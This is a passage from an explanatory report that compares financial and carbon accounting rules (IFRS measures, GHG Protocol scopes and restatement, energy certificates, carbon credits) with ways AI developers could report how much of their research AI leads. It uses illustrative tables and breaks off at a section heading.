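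Disclosure Hub's *More on management-defined performance measures* (2026) collects some of the responses. Many respondents accepted the technical reasoning but still had concerns. The UK's Financial Reporting Council said it expects companies not to present measures of how they would have performed without a significant event such as Covid-19. Deloitte questioned how a purely hypothetical event could have any substance to represent. Patrick Matos, a Brazilian professor and standard-setter, was most worried about adjustments not based on observable data, contracts or standard measurements.

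Matos's distinction is useful for AI. Another example in the staff paper is a landlord who multiplies the last month's rent by twelve. That figure is hypothetical too, but anyone can check the month's rent and repeat the multiplication. A claim about acceleration is closer to the crisis example. Suppose a developer finished 150 research projects in a year and believes it would have finished 100 without AI. A reconciliation of those figures has one line, "50 projects due to AI", which is the claim the reader wanted to check. Reconciliation therefore can't turn an acceleration estimate into a verified figure. It is more useful for an automation share, because the company can calculate both of the figures being reconciled from records of work that people and agents did.

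### A bridge for Anthropic's automation share

Existing rules wouldn't require such a bridge. The SEC's definition of a non-GAAP measure excludes operating statistics such as the number of employees, according to Winston & Strawn (2024), and an automation share would almost certainly count as an operating statistic. IFRS 18 covers only subtotals of income and expenses. IFRScommunity's *Identification of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)* notes that the standard excludes even a company's own figure for R&D expenditure. The SEC's 2020 guidance on operating metrics asks companies to define their metrics and disclose changes in method, but there is no standard figure to reconcile them to.

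A similar rule for AI could let each developer keep its own index, provided it also reported one common figure and listed each difference between the two. The developer would also have to restate earlier periods whenever it changed the rating model or the model's instructions.

The bridge below starts from Anthropic's 26% for August 2026, and its other numbers are invented. Suppose the common figure is the share of R&D work that AI leads, as rated by a model that all developers use, and that it excludes the upkeep of released products but includes work that leaves no record.

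| Step | Work AI leads | All work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 260 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Remove upkeep of released products | −60 | −100 | 22% |
| Add research that left no record | 0 | +100 | 20% |
| Re-rate borderline work with the shared model | −40 | 0 | 16% |
| Common figure | 160 | 1,000 | 16% |

If a rival reported 35% on its own index and 15% on the common figure, its apparent lead over Anthropic would come from its method.

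Two of the adjustments change the total, so the percentage points attributed to each line can depend on the order of the lines. The table therefore gives percentages and also amounts of work, which don't depend on the order.

Some lines would be easier to check than others. An outsider could test the removal of product upkeep by reading a sample of the records. The figure for unrecorded research would be an estimate, which the developer could support by asking some researchers to keep a diary for a week. Each line also needs its own definition, or developers could do what managers did with special items. For example, a company that wanted a low common figure could classify more of its agents' work as "upkeep".

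Restatement matters because the method will probably change. Anthropic calls its index a prototype and plans to publish its metrics regularly, according to Mint. Suppose it switches to a new rating model and reports 36% for December, up from 26% in August. If the new model rates the August records at 33%, AI's share rose by only 3 points, and the change of model accounts for the other 7.

Developers that keep their records could restate such figures more easily than most companies can restate their accounts, because rerunning a model on stored records takes little staff time. A survey is much harder to restate, because nobody can go back in time and ask researchers a differently worded question.

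### What the common figure could be

No such common figure exists yet. The simplest choice would be Anthropic's index. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index with their own data and outside validation. But if each company used its own model as the rater, a strict model would give a lower share than a generous one for the same work. Developers could avoid this by all running the same version of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Rivals wouldn't see each other's records, but staff might learn to describe their work in ways that raise or lower the model's ratings.

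The share of merged code that AI wrote is easier to count, but it covers only part of research. It also has little room to rise at a company that already reports 80%.

Benchmarks and perplexity scores are easier for outsiders to check, but they can't be the figure a company reconciles its own measure to, because no list of additions and subtractions converts a test score into a share of work.

Staff estimates of how much faster they work come closest to measuring acceleration. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites the organisation's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Publishing a reconciliation between two unreliable estimates wouldn't help much.

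The share of research compute that agents use has one advantage over all of these measures, because a developer could reconcile its total compute cost to its audited accounts. But the share wouldn't measure how much of the agents' work was useful.

The best candidate for a common measure is probably the share of tasks on Epoch AI's list that AI leads, with each task given a fixed weight. The ratings would still involve judgement, but the share measures the same thing as Anthropic's index, and developers could use their own records to reconcile their figures with it. The agents' share of compute could serve as a check, since a large rise in one share without the other would need explaining.

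Someone would also have to choose the common figure and make developers use it. The IASB could set one definition of operating profit because many countries require companies to follow its standards. AI developers have no equivalent body, and each has a reason to prefer the common figure that requires the least reconciliation with its own measure.

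## The GHG Protocol: whose emissions count, and in which scope

The most widely used rules for corporate carbon footprints began as a voluntary standard. The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development launched the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) in 1998, and its Corporate Standard came out in 2001. Many governments now base their disclosure laws on it. The standard is probably the closest precedent for one that AI developers might start among themselves.

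A company that follows the Corporate Standard compiles an inventory, a yearly account of the greenhouse gases connected with its business. The quantities are often simple to work out, because the company multiplies something it can count by a published emission factor, such as the US government's figure of 8.78 kg of carbon dioxide for each gallon of petrol burned. Deciding whose emissions they are is harder, because companies share ownership of plants, rent buildings and hire other firms to make deliveries. A company therefore has to decide which operations belong to it, and then which of the emissions connected with those operations to report.

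### Which operations belong to the company

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* describes three ways to make the first decision:

- **Equity share.** The company counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest in an operation, which is normally the percentage it owns.
- **Financial control.** It counts all the emissions of an operation if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies in order to gain economic benefits. Otherwise it counts none.
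- **Operational control.** It counts all the emissions if it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies, which is usually true of whoever runs the site. Otherwise it counts none.

Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year. Company A owns 40% of it and runs it. Company B owns the other 60% and has financial control.

| Approach | A reports | B reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
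| Equity share | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Financial control | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Operational control | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Any of the three approaches works if both companies use the same one, but each company chooses for itself. If A uses operational control and B uses financial control, both report 100,000 tonnes, and the plant appears to emit twice as much as it does. If they choose the other way round, neither counts the plant among its own operations, and it appears only as an investment, if they report on investments at all.

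According to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026), a company must apply the approach it chooses at every level of the organisation, so it can't pick whichever one makes each plant's emissions look lowest. It must also disclose its choice, so a reader at least knows that A's 100,000 and B's 100,000 may overlap.

The GHG Protocol is revising the Corporate Standard, partly because users asked for more comparable figures. The draft in its *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) would drop equity share. Only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions through CDP's environmental questionnaire in 2023 were using it. The draft recommends financial control, newly defined so that a company would include whatever it includes in its consolidated financial accounts. This definition is attractive because auditors have already checked what those accounts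 include.

Companies could still choose operational control, but they would have to give their reasons. The draft also recommends, but does not require, that they compare the operations each approach covers. Some respondents to the GHG Protocol's survey wanted a single approach for everyone, while others wanted to keep all the options. Perfect comparability may not be achievable, so the draft promises only "more" comparable reporting.

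### Three scopes, and one tonne in four inventories

For the second decision, the company sorts its emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from operations the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys and uses. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions along the company's value chain, from the production of the goods it buys to the use of the products it sells.

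A tonne of carbon dioxide from a gas power station might appear in four inventories:

| Company | Connection with the tonne | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | Burns the gas | 1 |
| Cloud company | Uses the electricity in a data centre | 2 |
| AI developer | Buys computing from the cloud company | 3 |
| Bank | Buys a chatbot service from the developer | 3 |

All four companies are correct to include the tonne in their inventories, because each has some influence over it. The power company could switch to another fuel, the cloud company could build its next data centre elsewhere, the developer could run its models more efficiently, and the bank could choose another chatbot.

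Adding the four inventories together would give a false total of four tonnes for the power station. A total for an economy should include scope 1 alone, where each tonne appears once as long as companies draw their organisational boundaries in the same way. This is why companies must report the scopes separately.

Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions by two methods that give different results. Scope 3 emissions are usually the largest and the hardest to measure. The GHG Protocol divides them into 15 categories and sets a minimum boundary for each. For example, a company reporting business travel must count emissions from the fuel the aircraft burns but may leave out those from building the aircraft.

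The two boundary decisions also affect each other. If a company rents a data centre on an operating lease, which leaves ownership with the landlord, the electricity normally falls under scope 2 if the company uses operational control, but it falls under scope 3 if the company uses financial control. Where a rule requires only scopes 1 and 2, a company that uses financial control can therefore leave that electricity out.

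The Corporate Standard makes scope 3 reporting optional. A separate Scope 3 Standard, published in 2011, makes it compulsory for companies that claim to follow that standard. The draft revision would end this split by requiring every company to report at least 95% of the scope 3 emissions within the minimum boundaries. It would also let companies leave out no more than 1% of scope 1 and 1% of scope 2. These limits are clearer than the present rule, under which companies can leave out activities if they disclose and justify the omission. But a company can't show that it has omitted no more than 5% without estimating what it omitted.

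The scope 3 working group is also considering data quality, how to treat investments, and a new category for other value-chain activities, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026).

### Restating the base year

Companies measure their progress on emissions against a base year, and an acquisition can make the comparison misleading. Suppose a company emitted 200,000 tonnes in its base year, 2020, and 180,000 in 2025. In 2025 it also bought a competitor whose emissions had fallen from 50,000 to 40,000 tonnes over the same period. The combined company emitted 220,000 tonnes in 2025, 10% more than the buyer emitted in 2020, even though both businesses cut their emissions.

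The Corporate Standard deals with this by requiring the company to recalculate its base year as if it had always owned the competitor. The new base is 250,000 tonnes, and emissions have fallen by 12% from that level. After a sale, the company removes the sold business's emissions from the base year, so that it can't meet a climate target by selling its dirtiest plant.

A company must also recalculate its base-year emissions when it outsources an activity or brings one in-house, changes its calculation method, or discovers an error, if the effect is significant. It doesn't recalculate for ordinary growth, such as opening a new factory, because its emissions have really risen and the figures should show that.

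The GHG Protocol distinguishes between emission factors that change because measurement has improved and those that change because emissions have. If scientists find that a fuel always released more carbon than they had thought, a company may need to recalculate its base-year emissions. If the local grid becomes cleaner as wind farms replace coal, the company does not recalculate them, because emissions have actually fallen.

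The word "significant" is the weak point because each company sets and discloses its own threshold, and a verifier confirms only that the company has followed its policy. A company with a 10% threshold could make an acquisition that adds 9% to its base-year emissions without restating them, while a competitor with a 5% threshold would have to restate. The Science Based Targets initiative, which validates companies' climate targets, removes much of this inconsistency by requiring a threshold of 5% or less. Several small changes can also add up to a significant one.

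### How much technology companies left out

Companies' scope 3 figures were still not comparable after twenty years of shared definitions. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) examined 56 large technology companies that had answered CDP's 2019 questionnaire, of which 22 sold software and IT services and 34 sold hardware. It compared each company's answers to CDP with the company's own published report and looked for three kinds of error.

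First, 68% of the software companies and 38% of the hardware companies published lower scope 3 emissions in their own reports than they gave CDP. Second, 15% of the 380 category figures did not cover the minimum boundary, for example because a company counted only certain kinds of transport under business travel. Third, companies left out whole categories, with 30% giving no figure for purchased goods and services and 43% giving none for the use of their products.

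To fill the gaps, Klaaßen and Stoll estimated each missing figure from similar companies. For instance, if the median software company emitted 50 tonnes for every $1 million of purchases, they would assign 10,000 tonnes to a competitor that made $200 million of purchases and reported no figure.

With these corrections, the companies' total emissions roughly doubled, from 360 million tonnes to 751 million. Slightly more than half of the missing 391 million tonnes came from suppliers and other upstream activities, and the rest from downstream activities such as customers using the products. The median company's footprint quadrupled. The smallest correction was 0.06%, and the largest multiplied one company's footprint by 185.

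This wide range harms comparability more than the average error does, because a reader could still rank the companies correctly if every one had left out half its emissions. A ranking based on published reports would have been unfair to Microsoft, Google and Apple, which had gaps of less than 20%.

The 751 million tonnes is probably not exact, and the method may bias it upwards. Klaaßen and Stoll raised incomplete figures that looked too low beside those of similar companies, but did not lower any that looked too high. They also treated a missing category as relevant unless the company specifically said it had no such emissions. But they assumed scopes 1 and 2 were complete, and any omissions there would make the true total higher.

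The gap between the two sets of published figures can be measured without such estimates, since both sets came from the companies. This gap accounted for 60% of the correction for software companies. A rule requiring each company to give everyone the same figure would have closed it, but better emission factors would not have.

Voluntary reporting standards did not clearly reduce omissions. The software companies that reported in accordance with the Global Reporting Initiative's standards had a larger median omission than those that didn't, while the reverse was true for hardware companies. With such small groups, either result could be due to which companies chose to use the standards.

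Investors often get emissions data from financial data providers, which may draw the boundary in different places. As Klaaßen and Stoll described them in 2021, MSCI's measure of carbon intensity used scopes 1 and 2, while Trucost's data also included direct suppliers. The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for two invented companies with equal sales:

| Thousand tonnes | Company X | Company Y |
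|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Direct suppliers | 150 | 50 |
| Rest of scope 3 | 800 | 50 |
| Total on the first boundary | 50 | 100 |
| Total on the second boundary | 200 | 150 |
| Full total | 1,000 | 200 |

X appears to emit half as much as Y within the first boundary but five times as much on the full total, even though neither provider would have made an error.

### From a voluntary standard to a legal duty

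Klaaßen and Stoll doubted that voluntary guidelines would produce accurate footprints and thought binding rules might work better. Voluntary reporting has spread. More than 22,000 companies disclosed environmental information through CDP in 2025, up from fewer than 5,000 in 2014, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026). Governments have also begun to make disclosure compulsory.

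The widest-reaching rule is IFRS S2, a climate standard issued in 2023 by the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), the IASB's sister board. It requires companies to disclose their emissions in all three scopes and to measure them using the Corporate Standard. Like the IASB's accounting standards, it binds companies only where a government adopts it. By July 2026, more than 40 jurisdictions were adopting it or had proposed to, including the UK, China and Japan. The ISSB relaxed some details in December 2025, for example by letting companies leave out emissions linked to derivatives.

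The European Union went further and then partly retreated. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, as first adopted, would have covered about 50,000 companies. In 2025 the EU postponed the reporting duty for many of them, and in December its legislators agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The new limit became law in early 2026. The EU has also been simplifying the directive's detailed reporting standards.

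California's SB 253 applies to US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. The state's Air Resources Board set a deadline of 10 August 2026 for the first reports, which cover scopes 1 and 2. Scope 3 reporting starts in 2027. The board said it wouldn't penalise companies for incomplete first reports if they had made a good-faith effort to keep their data. The first round is therefore a poor test of whether a legal duty makes figures more comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic both have revenue far above the threshold, so California can require them to report their emissions, while reporting their automation figures remains voluntary.

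These laws use the GHG Protocol's categories but don't all apply them in the same way. As of December 2025, the EU's climate standard required companies to use the financial control approach, whereas IFRS S2 let them choose among all three approaches. For the plant that A runs but B controls financially, A would report nothing in scopes 1 and 2 under the EU standard. Under IFRS S2, A could report nothing, 40,000 tonnes or 100,000 tonnes. If a law requires reporting but leaves these options open, companies' figures may not be comparable.

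The GHG Protocol also had a competitor in ISO 14064-1, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for company emissions. The two bodies agreed in September 2025 to develop standards together, and in July 2026 they announced that they would combine their corporate standards into one. GHG Protocol (2026) says the aim is to reduce fragmentation and duplication.

In December 2025 the GHG Protocol planned to consult the public on its revised Corporate Standard in mid-2026 and publish it by the end of 2027. The joint plan for the merger moves the consultation to the second quarter of 2027 and publication to the fourth quarter of 2028. By then, companies will have used the current edition, which dates from 2004, for 24 years, with separate guidance added to it. After that, the GHG Protocol intends to consider revisions every five years.

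AI developers would need to move much faster. OpenAI changed the basis of its agent-workday figure within three months. A standard for AI research could fix the boundary rules for several years, because ownership and contracts change slowly. It could keep the list of tasks in an annex that the standard-setter updates every few months.

### Metrics for each industry

Two companies may follow the same rules and still be hard to compare because they do different things. An airline's emissions come mostly from fuel and a software company's mostly from electricity and purchases, so their totals are a poor guide to which is better run. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) therefore wrote separate standards for 77 industries, each with metrics investors in that industry would probably want.

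SASB's standards add detail to an emissions inventory but don't replace it. Klaaßen and Stoll's 2021 review found that the standards included scope 1 emissions for only 22 industries and didn't require scope 2 or 3 emissions for any. The standard for software and IT services instead covers energy use, water use, data-processing capacity, and the percentage of that capacity a company outsources. The outsourcing figure lets a reader see when a company's energy use is low only because it outsources its data processing.

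SASB merged with another standard-setter in 2021, and the IFRS Foundation absorbed the combined organisation a year later. The ISSB now maintains SASB's standards, and companies that report under ISSB rules must consider them when deciding what to disclose. In July 2025 the ISSB proposed revising the SASB standards, starting with industries such as mining and oil and gas.

In a similar supplement, each AI developer could report the percentage of its research compute that it rents, the percentage of its research that contractors do, and the number of outside models its researchers use. These figures would help a reader judge whether two automation shares cover similar businesses, though none of them measures automation.

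### Who reports the contractor, the cloud partner and the rival's model?

Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's success rates have a complete rule for counting work that crosses the company's boundary, and this can change the result a lot. Suppose AI leads 260 of a developer's 1,000 units of research work. The developer then moves 350 of the other units, all data labelling done by people, to a contractor. Its automation share rises from 26% to 40% because the total has fallen to 650, although AI does the same work as before.

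The Corporate Standard offers two remedies. A developer that used operational control would keep the labelling in its own figure if it still directed the work from day to day. If it gave up that control, outsourcing would count as a structural change, and the developer would have to remove the labelling from its base year as well. If AI had led 50 of 1,000 units in the base year, and 350 of those 1,000 were the same labelling, the restated base would be 50 of 650, or about 8%. The share for the remaining work would then rise from 8% to 40%, and readers could no longer mistake the effect of the contract for new automation.

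Cloud partners are a harder case because they often supply more than machines. When a developer rents chips and decides which jobs to run on them, the research is clearly the developer's. But the cloud company's engineers may also use AI to make the developer's training runs more efficient, and the current definition of operational control leaves it unclear who has "full authority" over that work. The draft revision would assign it to whichever company has the greatest power or practical ability to direct the day-to-day activity. That seems a better test than ownership for AI research, although two companies that work closely together may disagree about which of them meets it.

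Equity share would give odd results, because an investor that owned a quarter of a developer would report a quarter of its research, including the part AI leads, even if none of the investor's staff had ever seen the models. Financial control works better for a laboratory inside a larger group, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet, because it puts the whole laboratory in the group's figure. But a reader interested in frontier research would also want a separate figure for the laboratory.

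If Anthropic's engineers used an OpenAI model to write training code, the work would belong in Anthropic's automation share because AI led it. OpenAI could also fairly say that its model was contributing to frontier research. Both claims can be true, just as the same tonne of emissions can be in the power company's scope 1 and the cloud company's scope 2. They are misleading only if someone adds them together, because that counts the same work twice.

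### An illustrative scope scheme for AI research

The scheme below is an illustration and not an existing standard. It adapts the three scopes to research work that AI leads:

- **Scope 1:** work inside the developer's boundary that its own models lead.
- **Scope 2:** work inside the boundary that models bought from other companies lead.
- **Scope 3:** AI-led work outside the boundary. The upstream part is what contractors and partners do for the developer, and the downstream part is AI research that others do with the developer's models.

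With invented numbers, one developer's report might look like this:

| Scope | AI-led work | All work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: own models | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 2: purchased models | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 3, upstream: contractors and partners | 150 | 250 | 60% |
| 3, downstream: others using its models | 90 | Not known | None |

The developer could honestly announce 20%, 26% if it included purchased models, or 33% if it also included its contractors (410 of 1,250). If its rival announced 30%, nobody could tell which company was ahead without knowing which scopes each figure covered.

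The scopes also serve different purposes. A regulator worried about recursive self-improvement would look first at scope 1, because only scope 1 covers work that a developer's model does to help build its own successor. Scope 2 shows how much the developer depends on other companies. If they all cut off its access, it would have to find another way to do 60 units of work. Downstream scope 3 shows how much one company's models contribute to research across the industry. A government that wanted an industry total would add scopes 1 and 2 across developers and leave out scope 3, which would count much of the same work again.

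Scope 3 would probably fail first. A company that sells access to a model can see how many tokens a customer uses, but often not whether the customer is training another model or writing a history essay. Finding out might mean reading confidential work. If the developer releases the model's weights, it can't even see the number of tokens. Carbon accounting has a similar difficulty with suppliers. Klaaßen and Stoll found that only a third of the suppliers that reported through CDP's supply-chain programme gave their own scope 3 emissions. AI developers could start with scopes 1 and 2 and add the upstream part of scope 3 for their largest contractors.

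A tonne is also a better unit than a piece of research. Published factors convert methane and other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents, and every company uses much the same ones. But no agreed factor converts an hour of an agent's time into an hour of a researcher's, and one company's 200 pieces of research might be trivial bug fixes while another's are new training methods.

Research work is also harder to assign to a source than emissions are. Fuel burns in a particular engine, but an engineer may plan an experiment with Claude, have an OpenAI model write the code and then correct it by hand. The scheme would need a rule for such cases, perhaps crediting the whole task to the model that did most of it. Under that rule, a model that did 40% of every task might never appear in the figures.

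Another question is how far back to count. If a developer trains its model on text that a rival's model generated, part of the rival's work is built into the new model. The GHG Protocol addresses the same problem with emissions from making a machine, which it puts in the buyer's scope 3 as "capital goods". Nobody could say how many units of AI research work a billion tokens of generated text represent, so it would be more honest to disclose this training in words than to invent a number.

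Finally, the draft Corporate Standard advises companies facing high uncertainty to avoid understating their emissions, and to avoid overstating them in the base year, so that they don't exaggerate their progress. For an automation share, the cautious direction depends on the reader. A safety regulator would prefer a developer to overstate how much AI does, because an unnoticed rise is the greater danger, but an investor paying for that automation would prefer an understatement. A standard would therefore have to call for the developer's best estimate and a range, so that each reader can decide which end to worry about.

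## Electricity certificates and carbon credits: rival methods and unobserved baselines

The GHG Protocol has two methods for calculating scope 2 emissions, which come from the electricity a company buys, and it requires companies to report both results. The methods differ in how they assign emissions that occurred. Carbon credits require a harder estimate, because they pay for emissions that didn't occur. AI developers face the assignment problem with automation shares and the estimation problem with acceleration factors.

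### Two figures for the same electricity

Nobody can trace electricity from a grid to one power station, because every plant on the grid feeds the same wires. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes the two methods of assigning emissions to a company that buys electricity. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where the company operates. The market-based method uses the company's own electricity purchases, documented by contracts or certificates.

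A renewable plant typically earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the power. To count one MWh of its own consumption as renewable, the buyer "retires" the certificate so that nobody else can claim the same MWh.

A hypothetical data centre uses 100,000 MWh of electricity a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Its owner buys certificates for 90% of the electricity.

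Location-based: 100,000 × 0.4 = 40,000 tonnes

Market-based: 10,000 × 0.4 = 4,000 tonnes

The servers and the power supply are the same in both calculations. If companies could choose either method, two identical data centres could report figures that differ tenfold.

Each figure also omits information that readers may want. A company that pays for a new wind farm gets no credit for it in the location-based figure. The market-based figure can fall while a company uses far more power. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* reports that the company's market-based emissions fell by 3% from 2024 to 2025 while its electricity load grew by 37%. Its location-based emissions would have risen unless emissions per kilowatt-hour on its grids had fallen by at least 27%.

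Since 2015 companies have had to report both figures wherever information on contracts exists. Together the figures work like a one-line reconciliation. In the example, a reader can see that certificates account for the 36,000-tonne difference between them, and can compare the company with others on either basis.

The market-based method also needs a rule for electricity that no certificate covers. For example, a grid might supply 1 million MWh and emit 400,000 tonnes, an average of 0.4 tonnes per MWh. If some customers buy certificates for 200,000 MWh and report zero emissions for that electricity, the remaining customers must account for all 400,000 tonnes, or 0.5 tonnes per MWh. Accountants call this rate the residual mix. If those customers used the grid average instead, they would report only 320,000 tonnes, and nobody would report the other 80,000. The data centre's market-based figure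 would be 5,000 tonnes with the residual mix, compared with 4,000 with the grid average.

### How certificates inflated reported cuts

The market-based method shows what a company bought, but many companies use it to claim that they have cut emissions. *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Anders Bjørn and colleagues, Nature Climate Change, 2022) tested such claims by following the emissions of 115 companies from 2015 to 2019. The Science Based Targets initiative had approved the climate goals of all 115 companies.

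The companies reported that their combined scope 2 emissions had fallen by about 31%. Bjørn and colleagues removed the reductions that came from certificates. The real fall was closer to 10%, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*, so certificates accounted for about two thirds of the reported cut. The companies were on track for the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal when certificates were counted, but barely in line with its weaker goal of staying well below 2°C when they were not.

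The argument depends on evidence that buying certificates rarely leads anyone to build a renewable plant. An existing wind farm will usually generate the same power whether or not it sells its certificates, and the extra income is often too small to determine whether a new one gets built. The study also projected the trend forward, and Bloomberg's *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports that 42% of the scope 2 cuts the companies had pledged would not be real unless the accounting changed.

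If some certificates helped to finance new plants, the true reduction would be between 10% and 31%. But the 10% doesn't measure what the companies achieved either, because grids were getting cleaner in those years and a company that did nothing would have reported lower location-based emissions.

### Matching electricity by the hour

The GHG Protocol opened a consultation on revised scope 2 rules on 20 October 2025. It proposed keeping both methods but making the market-based one much stricter for large companies.

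Under hourly matching, a certificate would count only against electricity that the company used in the same hour. Companies can now generally match over a year. Suppose the data centre in the example runs at a constant rate and gets all its certificates from one solar farm. The farm generates for eight hours a day, and in those hours it produces more than the data centre needs. Under hourly matching, its certificates would cover only a third of the data centre's electricity.

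| Method | Electricity counted as renewable | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | Not applicable | 40,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, matched by year | 90,000 MWh | 4,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, matched by hour | About 33,300 MWh | About 26,700 tonnes |

The second proposal, deliverability, would require the clean power to come from somewhere that could plausibly supply the company. If the solar farm were on a separate grid, the certificates wouldn't count, and the data centre's market-based figure would return to 40,000 tonnes.

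To make the rules practical, the GHG Protocol proposed to exempt companies below a size threshold and to let others without hourly data estimate their hourly use from standard load profiles. A "legacy clause" would protect existing long-term contracts. Companies without a residual mix figure for their grid would have to treat uncovered electricity as fossil power.

The location-based method would also require companies to use the most precise emission factor that was free, public and from a credible source. This should make companies on the same grid more comparable, but GHG Protocol reports that respondents still saw gaps, because some companies might buy more detailed factors and others might lack the consumption data to use a detailed factor. Requiring the best available data can therefore make each figure more accurate without making the figures comparable.

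### Google, Amazon and Meta disagree

Google wants the stricter rules. It began piloting hourly certificates in 2021, and says their prices show when clean power is scarce, which encourages developers to build storage and plants that can supply it at those times. In one US market, trading volume grew by 437% in a year, though from a very small base. Until recently, most registries, which track who owns a certificate, couldn't handle hourly ones.

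Mike Nolan of Schneider Electric, which advises companies on buying energy, thinks the market isn't ready. In pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026), he argues that most buyers lack a large energy team or specialist software, and that strict rules could discourage the contracts that have financed many renewable projects. Meta has these resources, but it has chosen to match its total yearly electricity use worldwide because its demand is growing so fast, according to S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026).

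A coalition that includes Amazon and Meta has promoted another approach, which counts the emissions a company's purchases avoid. A solar farm on a grid dominated by coal prevents more emissions than the same farm on a clean grid, so companies should get more credit for building there. The data centre's owner could buy 50,000 MWh, half of what the centre uses, from a solar farm that displaces coal power at 0.8 tonnes per MWh. This would avoid 40,000 tonnes, which equals the centre's location-based emissions.

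Gavin McCormick, who runs the nonprofit WattTime, supports this kind of accounting because it could make effective projects cheap. He told Trellis, in *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, that it offers a third option between strict, effective rules and lenient, ineffective ones. The economic argument is reasonable because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant emits it.

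But to calculate avoided emissions, a company has to estimate which power stations would have run without the solar farm, and whether someone else would have built the farm anyway, in which case the purchase avoided nothing. The Irish Times' *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (2024) reports critics' fears that companies could publish numbers with little relation to their real pollution. It also says that Amazon, Meta and Google all lobbied the GHG Protocol and paid for research that supported their positions. AI developers would probably do the same if someone started writing a standard for them.

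### The board considers publishing more figures

The scope 2 consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses. Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Objectors mainly said that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy, that it would create too much work, and that it should be optional.

Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of the respondents, so these percentages don't measure public opinion. Many of these respondents would have to report higher emissions under the new rules. Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, regards this as a strength because it would make a claim of zero emissions more credible. The group would let companies report avoided emissions, but separately.

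The board that oversees the standard discussed the results in July 2026. According to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), respondents held two incompatible views of what the market-based figure is for. One group wants it to prove that a purchase financed new clean power at the place and time of use. The other wants a large market that is easy to join, with yearly matching and few limits on location.

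In an informal poll, a large majority of the board favoured developing two market-based metrics, one for each view, with different rules about what companies could claim. The board left open whether companies would have to report both. If companies could choose one, most would presumably publish the lower number, and their figures would be less comparable than they are now. Requiring both would lengthen the report but keep the figures comparable.

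The technical working group was due to resume work in September. Until the combined standard with ISO is ready, GHG Protocol advises companies that want to report more to publish their physical emissions, their market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another. The data centre's owner would report 40,000 tonnes emitted and 40,000 tonnes avoided, but could not report net emissions of zero.

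### What happened, and what would have happened

GHG Protocol staff call an inventory "attributional" and an estimate of what an action changed "consequential" (GHG Protocol, 2025). An inventory assigns actual emissions to the companies connected with them. The rules for assigning them can be contentious, as the scope 2 dispute shows, but an auditor can inspect the electricity bill and the certificates. A reduction claim subtracts actual emissions from those that would have occurred without the action, and there is no bill for the electricity that would have been used.

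Carbon credits are a large business built on reduction claims. A project developer estimates how much would have been emitted without the project, measures what was emitted, and sells the difference:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

A project with a baseline of 100 tonnes and actual emissions of 80 earns 20 credits. If emissions would have been 85 tonnes without the project, only 5 of those credits represent a reduction. A baseline about 18% too high has therefore given the project four times as many credits as it should have received.

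An auditor could measure the 80 tonnes perfectly and still miss the error. If a company bought all 20 credits and used them to justify emitting another 20 tonnes, total emissions would be 15 tonnes higher than if neither the project nor the purchase had happened. The seller earns more from a high baseline, and a buyer who only wants a low reported figure has little reason to object.

### How many carbon credits were real

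*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, by Benedict Probst and colleagues (Nature Communications, 2024), reviews 14 studies of 2,346 carbon projects and 51 studies of similar work that earned no credits. All the studies used experiments or rigorous comparisons, such as between a protected forest and similar unprotected land. The 2,346 projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits ever issued.

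The review estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions. The results varied greatly by type of project:

| Type of project | Credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, a potent industrial gas | 16% |
| Supplying more efficient cookstoves | 11% |
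| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

The HFC-23 projects probably did best because their baseline was simplest. A factory with no law or payment to stop it would usually vent the gas, so most of the gas it destroyed was a real cut in emissions. But investors might have built a wind farm without carbon credits, and only they know how close the decision was.

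The review doesn't show that 84% of all credits are worthless, because researchers may have chosen to study the more doubtful kinds of project, and for some kinds the review had to rely on similar work outside the carbon market. But an error this large is hard to explain by the choice of studies alone, and it occurred in a market with written methods and paid auditors.

### Why acceleration is like a carbon credit

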